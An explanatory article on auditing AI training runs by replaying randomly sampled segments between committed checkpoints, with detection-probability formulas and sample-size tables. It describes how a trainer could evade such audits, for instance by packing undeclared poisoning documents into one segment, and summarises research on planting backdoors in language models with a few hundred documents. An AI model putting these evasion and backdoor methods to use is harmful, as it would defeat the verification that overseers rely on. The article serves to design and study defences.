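# Sampling Training Segments for Replay: Detection Probability and Compute Cost

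## What sampled replay checks and what the inspector has to decide

Sampled replay is a way to check that an AI training run took place as the organisation behind it declared. That organisation, the trainer, keeps a record of the run that includes copies of the model saved at regular intervals, and fixes the record so that nobody can later alter it unnoticed. An inspector then picks some of the stretches between saved copies, reruns them, and compares the results with the record. Much of the technical literature calls the trainer the prover and the inspector the verifier. The inspector uses a sample because repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the training did, which for the largest models means weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips.

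### Steps, checkpoints and segments

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time. In one step, the training program takes a small portion of the data, called a batch, and measures how badly the current model does on it. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which a small change would increase the error, and moves the weights the opposite way:

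new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Common optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients, so the weights alone are not enough to resume training where it stopped. A checkpoint saves the full state: weights, optimizer state and position in the data. Engineers already save checkpoints so they can restart after a crash. The trainer commits to a checkpoint by publishing a short cryptographic fingerprint of it. A segment is the stretch of steps between two consecutive committed checkpoints, so adjacent segments share a checkpoint.

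Suppose a trillion-parameter model trains for 200,000 steps, with a committed checkpoint every 200 steps, so the record has 1,000 segments. Each checkpoint is about 15 TB, or 15 bytes per parameter, which is enough for the weight and the optimizer's running averages. These are round numbers assumed to keep the arithmetic simple, and they don't describe any particular model.

### Why anyone would check a declared run

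*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) starts with a government that wants to enforce rules on large-scale training. From outside, a data centre training a useful model looks the same as one training a model for criminal use, because both need the same chips and differ at most in code and data. A rule on total training compute, on the share of steps spent on reinforcement learning, or on exploit code in the training text therefore has little effect unless someone can establish which computation took place. States have the same need, since each may hold back only if it can confirm that the other does too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists further rules that depend on the same knowledge, including a duty to disclose training compute and a halt on developing a model that poses unmanageable risks.

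The problem also arises when a company pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a model, meaning to train an existing model further on the company's own data. The provider could skip part of the work to save money, or could plant a hidden behaviour. Testing the finished model is a poor safeguard, because tampering can leave its benchmark score almost unchanged. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared an honestly trained image classifier with one whose training they had manipulated in short stretches to change its answers on ten chosen examples. All ten answers changed, but overall accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 percent.

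### One replay, from start to verdict

Suppose the sample includes segment 417 of the trillion-parameter run, which covers steps 83,201 to 83,400. The trainer provides the checkpoints at both ends of the segment and the list of batches between them. The inspector first computes the fingerprints of this material and checks that they match the commitment. The inspector then loads the starting checkpoint, including the optimizer state, and runs the 200 listed batches using the declared order, learning rate and random seeds. This produces a new set of weights for step 83,400, which the inspector compares with the recorded weights.

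The two sets will rarely agree to the last digit, because different chips round and add numbers in slightly different ways, so the inspector needs a measure of distance and a tolerance. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, used a ratio that is easy to interpret:

e = ‖replayed end − recorded end‖ / ‖replayed end − recorded start‖

The double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance across all the weights. The numerator is the distance between the replayed and recorded end weights, and the denominator is how far the weights moved during the replay. A perfect reproduction gives e = 0. If the recorded end is a copy of the recorded start, e = 1, because the record contains none of the movement seen in the replay. The segment passes if e is below the tolerance. Su and colleagues preferred to compare gradients. They run the same batch through the replayed end and the recorded end,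 then examine the differences between the two gradients' individual entries. They do this because operations such as clipping, which caps the size of an update, can shrink a deviation before it shows up in the weights.

A replay fails when rerunning the declared computation from the recorded start does not reproduce the recorded end within the tolerance. The cause might be skipped work, undeclared data, or tampering with the gradients. The term "fabricated segment" covers all of these.

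Segments can be checked without the inspector taking the trainer's weights. Shavit proposed a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. The trainer brings the checkpoints, data and settings into the cluster, the replay runs there, and the inspector learns whether the material matched its fingerprints and whether the segment passed.

### Why a fabricated segment does not spoil the later ones

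Replaying a later segment does not necessarily reveal a false stretch earlier in a training run. Most of the arithmetic of sampling follows from this.

The next state of a training run depends on its current state and the next batch, but not on how the run reached its current state. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this by describing gradient-based training as a Markov process, and the description still holds when the model of training includes random hardware noise at every step. Suppose the trainer fabricated segment 417 and trained honestly from its recorded end onwards. To replay segment 418, the inspector loads that false recorded end, runs 200 batches, and reaches the state recorded for the end of segment 418. Segment 418 passes, and so do the 582 segments after it. The fabrication may well have affected the finished model, but each replay takes its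 starting state as given. Only replaying segment 417 itself can expose the fabrication, and a single random draw has a one in a thousand chance of selecting it.

The experiments with SciCheck support this. In one test, Nguyen and colleagues fabricated the last tenth of each of 45 runs of small image classifiers and replayed ten random segments per run. Twenty-two runs passed. In 21 of them, none of the ten draws had landed on a fabricated segment. In the other, a draw landed on a segment that was partly genuine (35 of its 50 steps), and the tolerance was loose enough to let it through. So the comparison almost always worked on the segments the inspector replayed, and all but one of the misses came from the draw. When the tampering affected every step, every segment drawn failed, so no such run passed the spot-check.

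An audit by replay is therefore much like drawing balls from an urn. Of the K segments, D are fabricated, and the inspector draws n. For a given n, the chance of drawing at least one fabricated segment depends on their share, f = D/K, and is the same whether they come early or late in the run.

The urn model applies only if the segments belong to one continuous run. In OVIG, Su and colleagues ensured this by having neighbouring segments share a single committed state, with the first state tied to the declared starting model and the last to the model the trainer delivers. SciCheck does not yet include such a rule. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged the gap and noted that comparing the fingerprint of each segment's end state with that of the next segment's starting state would close it. The inspector should make this comparison at every join, because it takes almost no compute and a random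 sample would be unlikely to include the few joins where something is wrong, as Baker and colleagues also pointed out.

### Four designs, and how far their tests are from the frontier

Proof-of-learning is the oldest of the designs and is now mainly of historical interest. Jia and colleagues designed it to settle disputes over who owns a model and whether an untrusted machine in a distributed training job did its work honestly. The trainer saves the weights at a fixed interval, along with the indices and signatures of the data used between saves, and the inspector reruns selected stretches. They tested the scheme on two image classifiers, using 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels and runs of 78,000 steps. They argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training. Later researchers produced records that passed the original check with less computation, but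 later designs still replay training from a saved state.

Shavit proposed replay as part of a larger scheme for monitoring compute. Chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. For each logged fingerprint, the trainer would have to supply a training transcript (settings, data and checkpoints) that accounts for it. This requires more than proof-of-learning offers, because the party under suspicion ran the original training, knows the true transcript, and may be willing to use more compute to forge a transcript than the training itself used. Shavit named the stricter requirement "proof of training transcript". A check meets it if the check accepts true transcripts with high probability, finishes within a set time, and prevents anyone from producing a substantially different transcript that reliably passes without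 using more than a set amount of computing time. Shavit left the construction of such a check as an open problem and reported no replay experiments.

SciCheck is meant for scientists who verify one another's models. Before training, the trainer posts a full specification of the run to a tamper-evident ledger. The inspector then runs a statistical screen on the gradients that the trainer reports and replays ten segments of 50 steps each. Nguyen and colleagues evaluated SciCheck on 2,700 training runs of three kinds of small network, with between 100,000 and 500,000 parameters. All the statistical detectors they tried could barely distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones built from genuine statistics, but replay caught fabrications that the screen missed. The experiments did not implement the ledger commitments.

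OVIG deals with outsourced fine-tuning. The model's owner publishes the task, a provider does the training, and a committee replays a random sample of segments. The owner accepts the result unless a sampled segment fails. Su and colleagues tested the comparison on a language model (Qwen3-4B), two image models and a text classifier, with replays across ten types of graphics processor from two manufacturers. They trained 24.9 million parameters in the main language-model tests and up to about a billion in one test of honest replay. Their cost figures are for a million-step run that they modelled from measurements and did not execute.

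SciCheck's largest model is two million times smaller than a trillion-parameter model, and the trained part of OVIG's language model is about 40,000 times smaller. SciCheck's timings and OVIG's cost measurements each come from a single graphics processor, whereas frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues. These differences do not affect the sampling argument, which depends on the number of segments and not their size. But the small tests do not show whether honest replays of a very large distributed run would match the record closely enough for a tight tolerance to be workable.

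### What lies outside a replay

Baker and colleagues divided the verification of large-scale AI into four tasks: confirming that a trainer's declaration of its computing is accurate, confirming that the declared computing obeys the rules, ruling out undeclared work in known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres. Replay does only the first. If a trainer openly declared a run on data that included prohibited biological sequences, every segment would pass. Replay also reproduces whatever the declared program computes, so the inspector has to check separately that the program performs ordinary training.

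Hidden runs are the larger gap, because a run that the trainer never declared has no record to sample. Shavit conceded that if companies volunteered fingerprints of their training transcripts, this would not prove that they had trained nothing else. Finding undeclared runs takes other methods, such as power meters on the chips, tracking of chips from the factory onwards, and protection for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues pointed out that a calculating violator will exploit whichever of the four tasks the inspector performs worst, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If a secret data centre would escape notice half the time, raising the detection probability of replay from 95 to 99 percent improves the whole system very little.

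### The inspector's decisions

For the trillion-parameter run the inspector knows that K = 1,000 and that each replay repeats a thousandth of the original training. D is unknown. The aim is a high enough detection probability, the chance that the audit finds at least one fabricated segment, written 1 − β, where β is the chance of missing them all. Planning such an audit comes down to eight decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones:

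1. What is the smallest fabricated share f that the audit should be able to catch?
2. How many segments n must the inspector replay to catch a fabrication of that size with the desired probability?
3. Where should the tolerance lie, given that some honest segments will fail and some fabricated ones may pass?
4. How does the trainer fix the record before the draw, so that it cannot learn the choice in advance?
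5. Should every draw be random, or should some replays go to segments that look suspicious?
6. How should the inspector divide effort between cheap, rough checks and expensive, exact ones, a problem that nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also face?
7. What will the plan cost in compute and storage, and which earlier choice should give way if the cost is too high?
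8. What penalty would deter the fabrications that the sample would probably miss?

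## Setting the smallest fabrication worth catching

Suppose an inspector replays 50 of the 1,000 segments in the trillion-parameter run. The sample will almost certainly include a fabricated segment if the trainer fabricated 250, but the chance is only 5 percent if the trainer fabricated one. Before choosing a sample size, the inspector therefore has to decide the smallest fabricated share f that would matter, and accept that most fabrications below it will get through.

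Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, wrote that any check that uses much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss a record that is false in only a few data points. They therefore concentrated on records that are false in a substantial part of the data. They also listed what a cheater might want and what an inspector would have to detect in each case, leaving a multiplier unspecified in several of these definitions. For example, if a trainer understates the length of a run, the test must detect training on more than k times the declared number of data points, for some k above 1. k and f cannot be derived from the mathematics of sampling because they depend on what the cheater stands to gain. Nuclear inspectors similarly start from a "significant quantity" of material, roughly enough for one bomb.

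### Saving compute

A cloud provider that skips a tenth of the training saves about a tenth of its computing bill. In their model of a provider's incentives, Su and colleagues split the gain from cheating into the training cost that the provider avoids and any private value it gets if the owner accepts the altered model. A provider that only wants to save money has no private value to add, so

gain ≤ f × cost of the full run

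The two sides are equal only if fabricating a segment costs nothing.

Shavit projected that a trillion-parameter model, trained on the amount of data that makes best use of the compute, would need 1.27 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. One Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, would take 1.47 million days to do this at full speed. If the illustrative run is this size, each segment takes 1,470 chip-days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $71 million and skipping one segment saves about $71,000. Few providers would risk a contract of that size to save a tenth of a percent. Skipping 10 percent would save $7 million, which is more tempting. A threshold of 5 or 10 percent therefore seems reasonable for this aim, and a few dozen draws are enough to meet it.

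The provider could also skip a little work in every segment. This is easier to catch, because f is the share of segments that contain a deviation, regardless of how much work is missing from each. Leaving out a tenth of every batch saves as much work as leaving out a tenth of the segments, but it raises f from 10 to 100 percent. Su and colleagues tested this kind of skimping by processing only nine of the ten portions in each declared batch. They did this in 200 of 1,000 segments for each of four models, and their gradient comparison rejected all 200 and none of the 800 honest segments. If replay is this sensitive, the inspector can plan for whole skipped segments, since they give the smallest f for a given saving.

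Skipped work can matter for reasons other than the compute it saves. Choi and colleagues included a trainer who avoids training on required data, such as data meant to make the model safer. If training on that data takes up the last 20 of the 1,000 segments, skipping it saves only 2 percent of the compute but leaves the requirement entirely unmet. In this case, the inspector should treat those 20 segments as a small run of their own, in which f is 100 percent, and sample from them separately.

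### Freeing chips for undeclared training

A trainer may care less about the money than about the chips. While the record shows them working on a fabricated segment, they are free to train something else. The conversion is simple:

freed chip-days = f × chip-days in the declared run

The inspector compares this with the smallest hidden run that would be worth the risk. Shavit's estimates of training compute give a sense of the range:

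| Hidden run | H100-days at full speed | Share of the declared run (f) | Fabricated segments, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3,640 | 0.25% | 3 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 6,670 | 0.45% | 5 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 29,600 | 2.0% | 20 |
| Projected 280-billion-parameter model | 115,000 | 7.8% | 78 |

The shares hold if the hidden and declared runs are equally efficient, even though real training never reaches a chip's full speed. If the declared run occupies 14,700 chips for 100 days, each segment lasts 2.4 hours, and a run the size of PaLM needs about two days of the whole cluster. The table also assumes that fabrication takes no compute. Any compute the trainer used for it would come out of the freed time, which would raise f.

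Which row to use is a policy judgement. Verifiers don't need to catch another GPT-3, but better algorithms reach a given level of capability with less compute each year. Shavit noted that enforcing a rule about a fixed capability would therefore take more and more inspection, while enforcing a rule about the largest runs of the day would not. He also conceded that fine-tuning an existing model can do serious harm with little compute. A hidden fine-tuning job might fit inside a single segment, in which case sampling is a poor way to catch it.

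Chips outside the monitoring system also affect the threshold. Shavit pointed out that older chips and consumer hardware put a floor under the size of run that his scheme could detect. If the smallest useful run takes R chip-days and the trainer can find U chip-days elsewhere, only the difference has to come from fabricated segments:

f = (R − U) / chip-days in the declared run

With R = 29,600 and U = 10,000, f falls from 2.0 to 1.3 percent, assuming the trainer can divide the hidden run between the two sets of chips. Once U reaches R, the trainer has no reason to fabricate anything, so stricter sampling has no benefit.

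The trainer can also take the chip time from several declared runs. With ten runs of this size, the trainer could put two of the 20 fabricated segments in each, and an inspector who audited only one run would face an f of 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent. Shavit discussed a similar case, in which several companies each lend a few chips to one hidden run, and suggested that an international inspector treat them as a single large trainer. The threshold should therefore be a number of chip-days across all runs declared in a given period, and the inspector should be able to sample segments from any of them.

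### Staying under a compute limit on paper

Under a rule that forbids training runs of more than H operations, Shavit guaranteed detection only for runs that reach 2H. His inspectors rely on the weight fingerprints that chips log at random moments. A fingerprint from the first H operations doesn't show a violation, because the trainer could have stopped right after it, so only later fingerprints count as evidence. In a run that stops at 1.01H, about one fingerprint in a hundred comes from beyond the limit, and the chance of finding any approaches zero as the overrun shrinks. A run that reaches 2H has done H operations beyond the limit, so inspectors can plan their sample around a definite amount of incriminating work.

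A government that wants reliable detection at H can set the formal limit at H/2, as Shavit noted, although this would also restrict honest runs between H/2 and H. He also argued that missing an overrun of less than a factor of two may matter little, because a model's average error falls at best logarithmically as compute grows. But he wrote in the same paper that these scaling laws do not yet reliably predict what a model will be able to do. A dangerous ability could therefore appear between H and 2H even if average error changes little.

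An inspector who audits segments faces the same difficulty and still has to choose the smallest overrun worth catching. A trainer who declares H operations but performs 1.1H has to fit the extra 0.1H into segments that look normal in the record. If no segment can contain more than twice its declared training without standing out, the extra operations take up at least 100 of the 1,000 segments, so f is at least 10 percent. An overrun of 1 percent needs only ten false segments, while a trainer who performs 2H has to falsify all 1,000.

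How much extra training a segment can hide has to be measured by experiment. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and recorded the run as 18 segments. They added undeclared data to one segment, either 50 percent more of the same kind or 5 percent of a different kind. In both cases the weights moved noticeably further than in neighbouring segments, and replay confirmed the mismatch. If a 50 percent addition is visible, a 10 percent overrun has to be spread over at least 200 of the 1,000 segments. The model was small, though, and they warned that a modest addition to a few segments would escape their tests.

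Sampling cannot help if the declared starting weights came from earlier training, because every segment replays correctly even though the record understates the total compute. Shavit proposed requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. The inspector can then regenerate these weights and compare them with the first checkpoint, which takes one check and no sampling.

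### Changing one behaviour

Changing what a model does in one situation can take very little training. Su and colleagues changed the image classifier's ten chosen answers with almost no loss of accuracy, using one random stretch of 100 steps per answer in a run of 10,000 steps. Each stretch is 1 percent of the run, so all ten together are at most 10 percent. The same method changed all ten answers in Qwen3-4B, and that model's next-token accuracy rose by 0.02 percentage points.

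In the trillion-parameter run, 100 consecutive steps are half a segment, so they touch one or two segments and f is 0.1 or 0.2 percent. If the manipulation had to grow with the length of the run, 1 percent would mean 2,000 steps, or about ten segments. The choice of f therefore depends on whether the number of altered steps or their share of the run matters.

Su and colleagues did not vary the length of the run to find out, but research on planted training documents suggests a number. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden response that in this case made the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The backdoor failed at every model size with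 100 documents and worked at every size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

Gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic cautioned in its summary of the study that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Later work has partly extended it. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that when a model was fine-tuned to misuse its software tools, success again depended on the number of examples rather than their share, but more examples were needed. The behaviour appeared in no run with fewer than 750 examples and became common from about 1,000. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that poisoning a small share of the pretraining data had effects that persisted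 through later training on clean data and left benchmark scores unchanged.

If a fixed number of documents is enough, the smallest f worth catching falls as runs get longer, which is awkward for audits. Doubling the length of a run while keeping segments the same size halves the share of the run that those documents occupy.

### The same documents, scattered or packed together

Suppose a trainer adds 250 undeclared documents to the training data. If each lands in a different segment, 250 of the 1,000 segments are false and f is 25 percent. If all 250 land in one segment, f is 0.1 percent. The inspector needs 11 draws for a 95 percent chance of catching the first case and 950 for the second. Scattering the documents at random, as Souly and colleagues did, would put them in about 221 different segments, because some segments would receive more than one.

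The 25 percent figure assumes a replay exact enough to detect one changed document, which is demanding. If the trillion-parameter model trains on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, the ratio Souly and colleagues used, it trains on 20 trillion tokens in total, or 100 million per step. Their planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, about one part in 60,000 of a step's data. In OVIG's tests on two language models, changing a single input token was enough to make a replay fail, but those tests involved far smaller training jobs. Choi and colleagues said that their method cannot yet detect small additions of data or inserted backdoors.

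Let r be the chance that replaying a segment reveals one changed document, and assume that replay always reveals 250 changed documents in the same segment. A single random draw exposes the scattered version with probability 0.25 × r and the packed version with probability 0.001, so the scattered version is easier to catch when r is above 0.4 percent. If the tolerance is so loose that r is practically zero, the inspector has almost no chance of detecting the scattered documents, however many segments are replayed.

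Packing many of the documents into each batch may make them less effective. Souly and colleagues found that a model then needed to see more of them, and that later clean training slowly weakened the effect. But an inspector shouldn't rely on this, because in one test on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, five fully poisoned batches in a schedule of 143,000 left a partly working backdoor. Those five batches held about 5,000 examples, many more than 250, but five consecutive batches would normally fit inside one segment of the illustrative run.

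Longer segments don't solve the problem either. If the inspector divides the run into 100 segments instead of 1,000, one false segment makes up 1 percent of the record, but each replay takes ten times as much compute. When all the tampering is in one segment, the detection probability equals the share of the run that the inspector replays.

### Harmful data that the trainer declared

All of this concerns documents missing from the declared data. Souly and colleagues considered a different threat, in which an outsider puts documents on the web and a developer trains on them without noticing. Those documents are part of the declared data, so replay would not catch the attack. Their result still indicates how few documents can matter.

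Outsiders are a realistic threat. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that planted comments could reach about 0.13 percent of the documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training text for open models. Finding these comments requires examining the data. Replay still helps by giving evidence that the data under examination is the data the trainer used. Choi and colleagues defined success against backdoors as a record that lets an auditor find them by examining the code or the data.

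The plausible values of f for the illustrative run therefore cover a wide range, and random sampling suits only some of the aims:

| Cheater's aim | Plausible f | Does random sampling suit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Save compute | 5–10% or more; 100% if the trainer skimps on every batch | Yes |
| Free chips for a hidden run | 2% for a run the size of PaLM; 8% for a projected 280-billion-parameter model | Yes for large hidden runs; expensive below about 1% |
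| Hide a compute overrun | 10% for an overrun of a tenth; 100% at twice the limit, if no segment hides more than its own length | Yes for large overruns; the starting weights need a separate check |
| Change one behaviour, with alterations scattered | 22–25% for 250 documents | Only if a replay can notice one changed document |
| Change one behaviour, with alterations packed together | 0.1–0.2% | No, unless the inspector replays most of the run |
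| Train on harmful data that the trainer declares | 0% | No; someone has to examine the data |

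## Calculating how many segments to replay

Once the inspector has chosen f, the number of replays, n, can be calculated under three assumptions: replay detects every fabricated segment in the sample, each segment is equally likely to be selected, and the trainer cannot learn the selection in advance. The audit then misses fabrication only if all n draws land on honest segments, which happens with probability β.

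### The simple formula

Suppose the inspector returns each segment to the pool after replaying it, so the same segment can come up twice. Nobody would run an audit this way, but it gives a simple formula that is usually close to the right answer. If f is 10 percent, each draw has a 90 percent chance of landing on an honest segment. The draws are independent, so the chances multiply. Two draws both miss with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent, and ten draws all miss with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 35 percent. In general,

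β = (1 − f)ⁿ

To solve for n, take the logarithm of both sides and divide by ln(1 − f):

n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − f)

With f = 10 percent and β = 5 percent, this is −2.996 / −0.1054 = 28.4, so the inspector needs 29 draws.

There is also a version for mental arithmetic. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, and −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. For 95 percent detection, therefore,

n ≈ 3 / f

The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90 percent detection and 4.6 for 99 percent, so moving from 90 to 99 percent doubles the number of draws. The shortcut never gives too few draws. At f = 50 percent, it gives six when five would be enough. It is badly off only when the sample is a large part of the run, because it assumes that each segment is put back after being drawn, and that assumption then makes a significant difference.

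### The exact formula

A real inspector replays n different segments. The first draw misses with probability (K − D)/K. If it does, there are K − 1 segments left and all D fabricated ones are still among them, so the second draw misses with probability (K − D − 1)/(K − 1), which is slightly lower. Multiplying n of these fractions together gives

β = C(K − D, n) / C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator counts the samples that contain only honest segments, and the denominator counts all possible samples.

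Each clean replay slightly raises the chance that the next draw finds a fabricated segment. If ten of the trillion-parameter run's 1,000 segments are fabricated, that chance starts at 1 percent and rises to 1.33 percent after 250 clean replays, when 750 segments remain. The simple formula leaves out this increase, so it overestimates the number of draws needed.

Statisticians have used the exact formula for decades to inspect factory goods. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on such inspections, gives a more general form in which the buyer accepts a delivery if the sample contains at most c defective items. An inspector of training runs has no reason to overlook a fabricated segment, so c is zero and the general form reduces to the exact formula. Recent designs for auditing outsourced training also use this formula. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes an audit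 of fine-tuning by a cloud provider, works through an example with the same numbers as the illustrative run. If the provider alters 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checks 10 blocks (1 percent), the client catches the provider about 65 percent of the time.

The exact formula can't be rearranged to give n directly. The inspector has to try successive values of n until β falls below the target, which takes a computer no time at all. By hand, it helps that D and n can change places without affecting the result:

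β = C(K − n, D) / C(K, D)

For ten fabricated segments, β is the product of only ten fractions, however large the sample. With 258 draws, the fractions run from 742/1,000 down to 733/991, and β is 4.98 percent. With 257 draws, β is 5.05 percent, so 258 is the smallest sample that reaches 95 percent detection. When D is small, β is also close to (1 − n/K) raised to the power D, which is the basis of the IAEA's approximation.

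### Sample sizes for the illustrative run

The exact formula gives these sample sizes for a run of 1,000 segments. The last column shows the simple formula's results for comparison.

| Fabricated segments (D) | Share (f) | Draws for 90% | Draws for 95% | Draws for 99% | 95%, simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25% | 8 | 11 | 16 | 11 |
| 100 | 10% | 22 | 29 | 43 | 29 |
| 50 | 5% | 44 | 57 | 86 | 59 |
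| 20 | 2% | 108 | 138 | 204 | 149 |
| 10 | 1% | 205 | 258 | 368 | 299 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 369 | 450 | 601 | 598 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 684 | 777 | 900 | 1,497 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 900 | 950 | 990 | 2,995 |

The two formulas agree to within one or two replays down to about 5 percent. At 1 percent, the simple formula gives 41 more replays than necessary, and in the last two rows it gives more replays than there are segments.

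Each row corresponds to an aim a cheating trainer might have. Catching a provider that skips a tenth of the work requires 29 replays. Catching a hidden run the size of PaLM, which would take up about 20 segments, requires 138. A hidden run the size of Chinchilla would take up only about five segments, and catching it requires 450 replays, or almost half of the training.

The choice of detection probability is partly a matter of custom. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a 10 percent chance of accepting a bad delivery, or 90 percent detection, as the usual standard in industry, while the US Department of Energy asks for 95 percent confidence when it checks stocks of nuclear material. In the table, 99 percent detection takes about twice as many replays as 90 percent when 100 segments are fabricated. When only one is fabricated, it takes just a tenth more, because 90 percent detection already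 requires 900 replays.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that the inspector can be certain of hitting a fabricated segment only after drawing K − D + 1 segments, one more than the number of honest ones. With 100 fabricated segments, that means 901 replays instead of 29.

These figures are for audits that find nothing. An audit of an honest trainer always runs to the end, but an inspector who stops at the first failure will usually finish sooner if the trainer has cheated. When segments are drawn in random order, the first of D fabricated segments appears on average at draw (K + 1)/(D + 1), which is about the tenth draw when D is 100 and the 91st when D is 10.

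### Counting in the right unit

K, D and n must all count the same thing, the stretch of training that one replay tests. This is easy to get wrong when the inspector draws single steps but has to start each replay from an earlier checkpoint. Xia and colleagues designed such an audit for outsourced fine-tuning, with a checkpoint every five steps. In a run of 200 steps with five altered ones, ten random draws have a 23 percent chance of selecting an altered step. But a replay may also cross an altered step on its way from the checkpoint to the step that was drawn. Taking this into account, Xia and colleagues calculated a 55 percent chance that at least one replay would cross an altered step. In the illustrative run the inspector draws and replays whole segments, so counting what is drawn gives the same result as counting what is replayed.

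An inspector could also decide on each segment separately, replaying it with a fixed probability p. The chance of missing all the fabricated segments is then (1 − p) to the power D. For ten fabricated segments and 95 percent detection, p must be 25.9 percent, which means 259 replays on average instead of exactly 258. The drawback is that the inspector doesn't know in advance how much compute the replays will take.

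### Why a longer run hardly needs a larger sample

If the fabricated share stays the same, a run ten times as long needs far fewer than ten times as many checks. Suppose the trainer fabricated 1 percent of the segments. For 95 percent detection, the inspector needs 258 draws from a record of 1,000 segments and 294 from a record of 10,000. However long the run gets, the number never exceeds 299, the answer from the simple formula. Run length matters only because the inspector never draws the same segment twice, which slightly reduces the number of draws needed. This saving shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer.

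Los Alamos National Laboratory relies on the same fact when it checks its nuclear material. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* tabulates the sample sizes needed to detect defects with 95 percent confidence. When 10 percent of the items are defective, a store of 100 items needs a sample of 25, while stores of 938 and ten million items both need a sample of 29.

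The inspector replays a smaller share of a larger training run. Twenty-nine replays are 2.9 percent of a run with 1,000 segments but only 0.29 percent of one with 10,000. The inspector can also reduce this share in a run of fixed length by asking for more frequent checkpoints, although the trainer then has more to store. Twenty-nine replays are still enough only if the fabricated share of segments doesn't fall as the segments get shorter. That is a fair assumption if the provider skips a tenth of the work, but not if the manipulation fits inside a single short segment.

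The rule fails when the number of items to be detected is fixed instead of their share. Shavit's plan for inspecting chips uses the same ratio of logarithms, but f is the share of a company's chips that took part in a forbidden run and logged evidence of it. A run the size of GPT-3 needs a certain number of chips, whatever else the company owns, so f shrinks as the stock grows. Shavit calculated that to catch such a run with 90 percent probability within 30 days, inspectors would have to examine 243 chips a year if the company had 1,000, 24,300 if it had 100,000, and 2.43 million if it had ten million, which is about 24 percent of the stock in each case. For a projected trillion-parameter model, which needs far more chips, 60 inspections a year are enough for a stock of 100,000.

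### Why one fabricated segment is so hard to catch

Both results come from the same formula. The shortcut n ≈ 3/f sets the number of replays, and it depends on the fabricated share. Dividing both sides by K gives the part of the run that the inspector has to replay:

n / K ≈ 3 / D

The fraction of the run that the inspector must replay depends on the number of fabricated segments, not on the length of the run. If 100 segments are fabricated, the inspector must replay about 3 percent of the run, whether it has a thousand segments or a million. If ten are fabricated, the fraction is about 30 percent by the shortcut, or 26 percent by the exact calculation. If only three are fabricated, the shortcut gives 100 percent.

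If only one segment is fabricated, the detection probability is n/K, so 95 percent detection requires replaying 95 percent of the run. Each replay adds a tenth of a percentage point to the detection probability. With 100 fabricated segments, the first replay adds ten points and the 29th adds half a point, so the inspector gets most of the benefit from the early replays.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a study of how to check compressed language models against the originals, gives both a lower and an upper limit on the number of draws needed. If a fraction f of the items is fabricated, n draws contain n × f fabricated items on average, and the chance of finding at least one can't be larger than this average. A 95 percent chance of detection therefore requires at least 0.95/f draws, and 3/f is always enough. The number required is exactly 0.95/f when only one segment is fabricated,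 and close to 3/f when a long run contains many fabricated segments.

In the example from *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, someone has altered 100 of the 27 million blocks of numbers that make up a compressed model with seven billion parameters. A spot-check needs between 260,000 and 810,000 blocks. As the number of altered blocks falls towards one, the spot-check grows into a complete rebuild of the compressed model, and the paper concludes that the checker should then simply do the rebuild. That is sensible for compression, which takes little compute to repeat, but few inspectors could repeat an entire frontier training run. If a single false segment would do unacceptable harm, uniform random sampling is unsuitable, and the inspector needs some other basis for choosing which segments to replay.

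### The formula tested on fabricated runs

Xia and colleagues checked the exact formula and some variants of it by simulating 630,000 audits, 500 for each of 1,260 combinations of attack and sampling method. In 98.7 percent of the combinations, the predicted detection probability fell within the 95 percent margin of error around the simulated one. This suggests that the arithmetic and the software are correct, but it doesn't test which segments would fail a replay, because the researchers set that by assumption.

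For SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues trained three kinds of small network: one that classifies particle physics data, one that tells photographs of cats from those of dogs, and one that compresses and reconstructs handwritten digits. They fabricated the last 10, 30 or 50 percent of each run, with 45 runs for each combination of network and fabricated share, and then replayed ten random segments per run. The simple formula gives an upper limit on how many of these runs should pass.

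| Fabricated share | Most that should pass, (1 − f)¹⁰ | Runs that passed, range over the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

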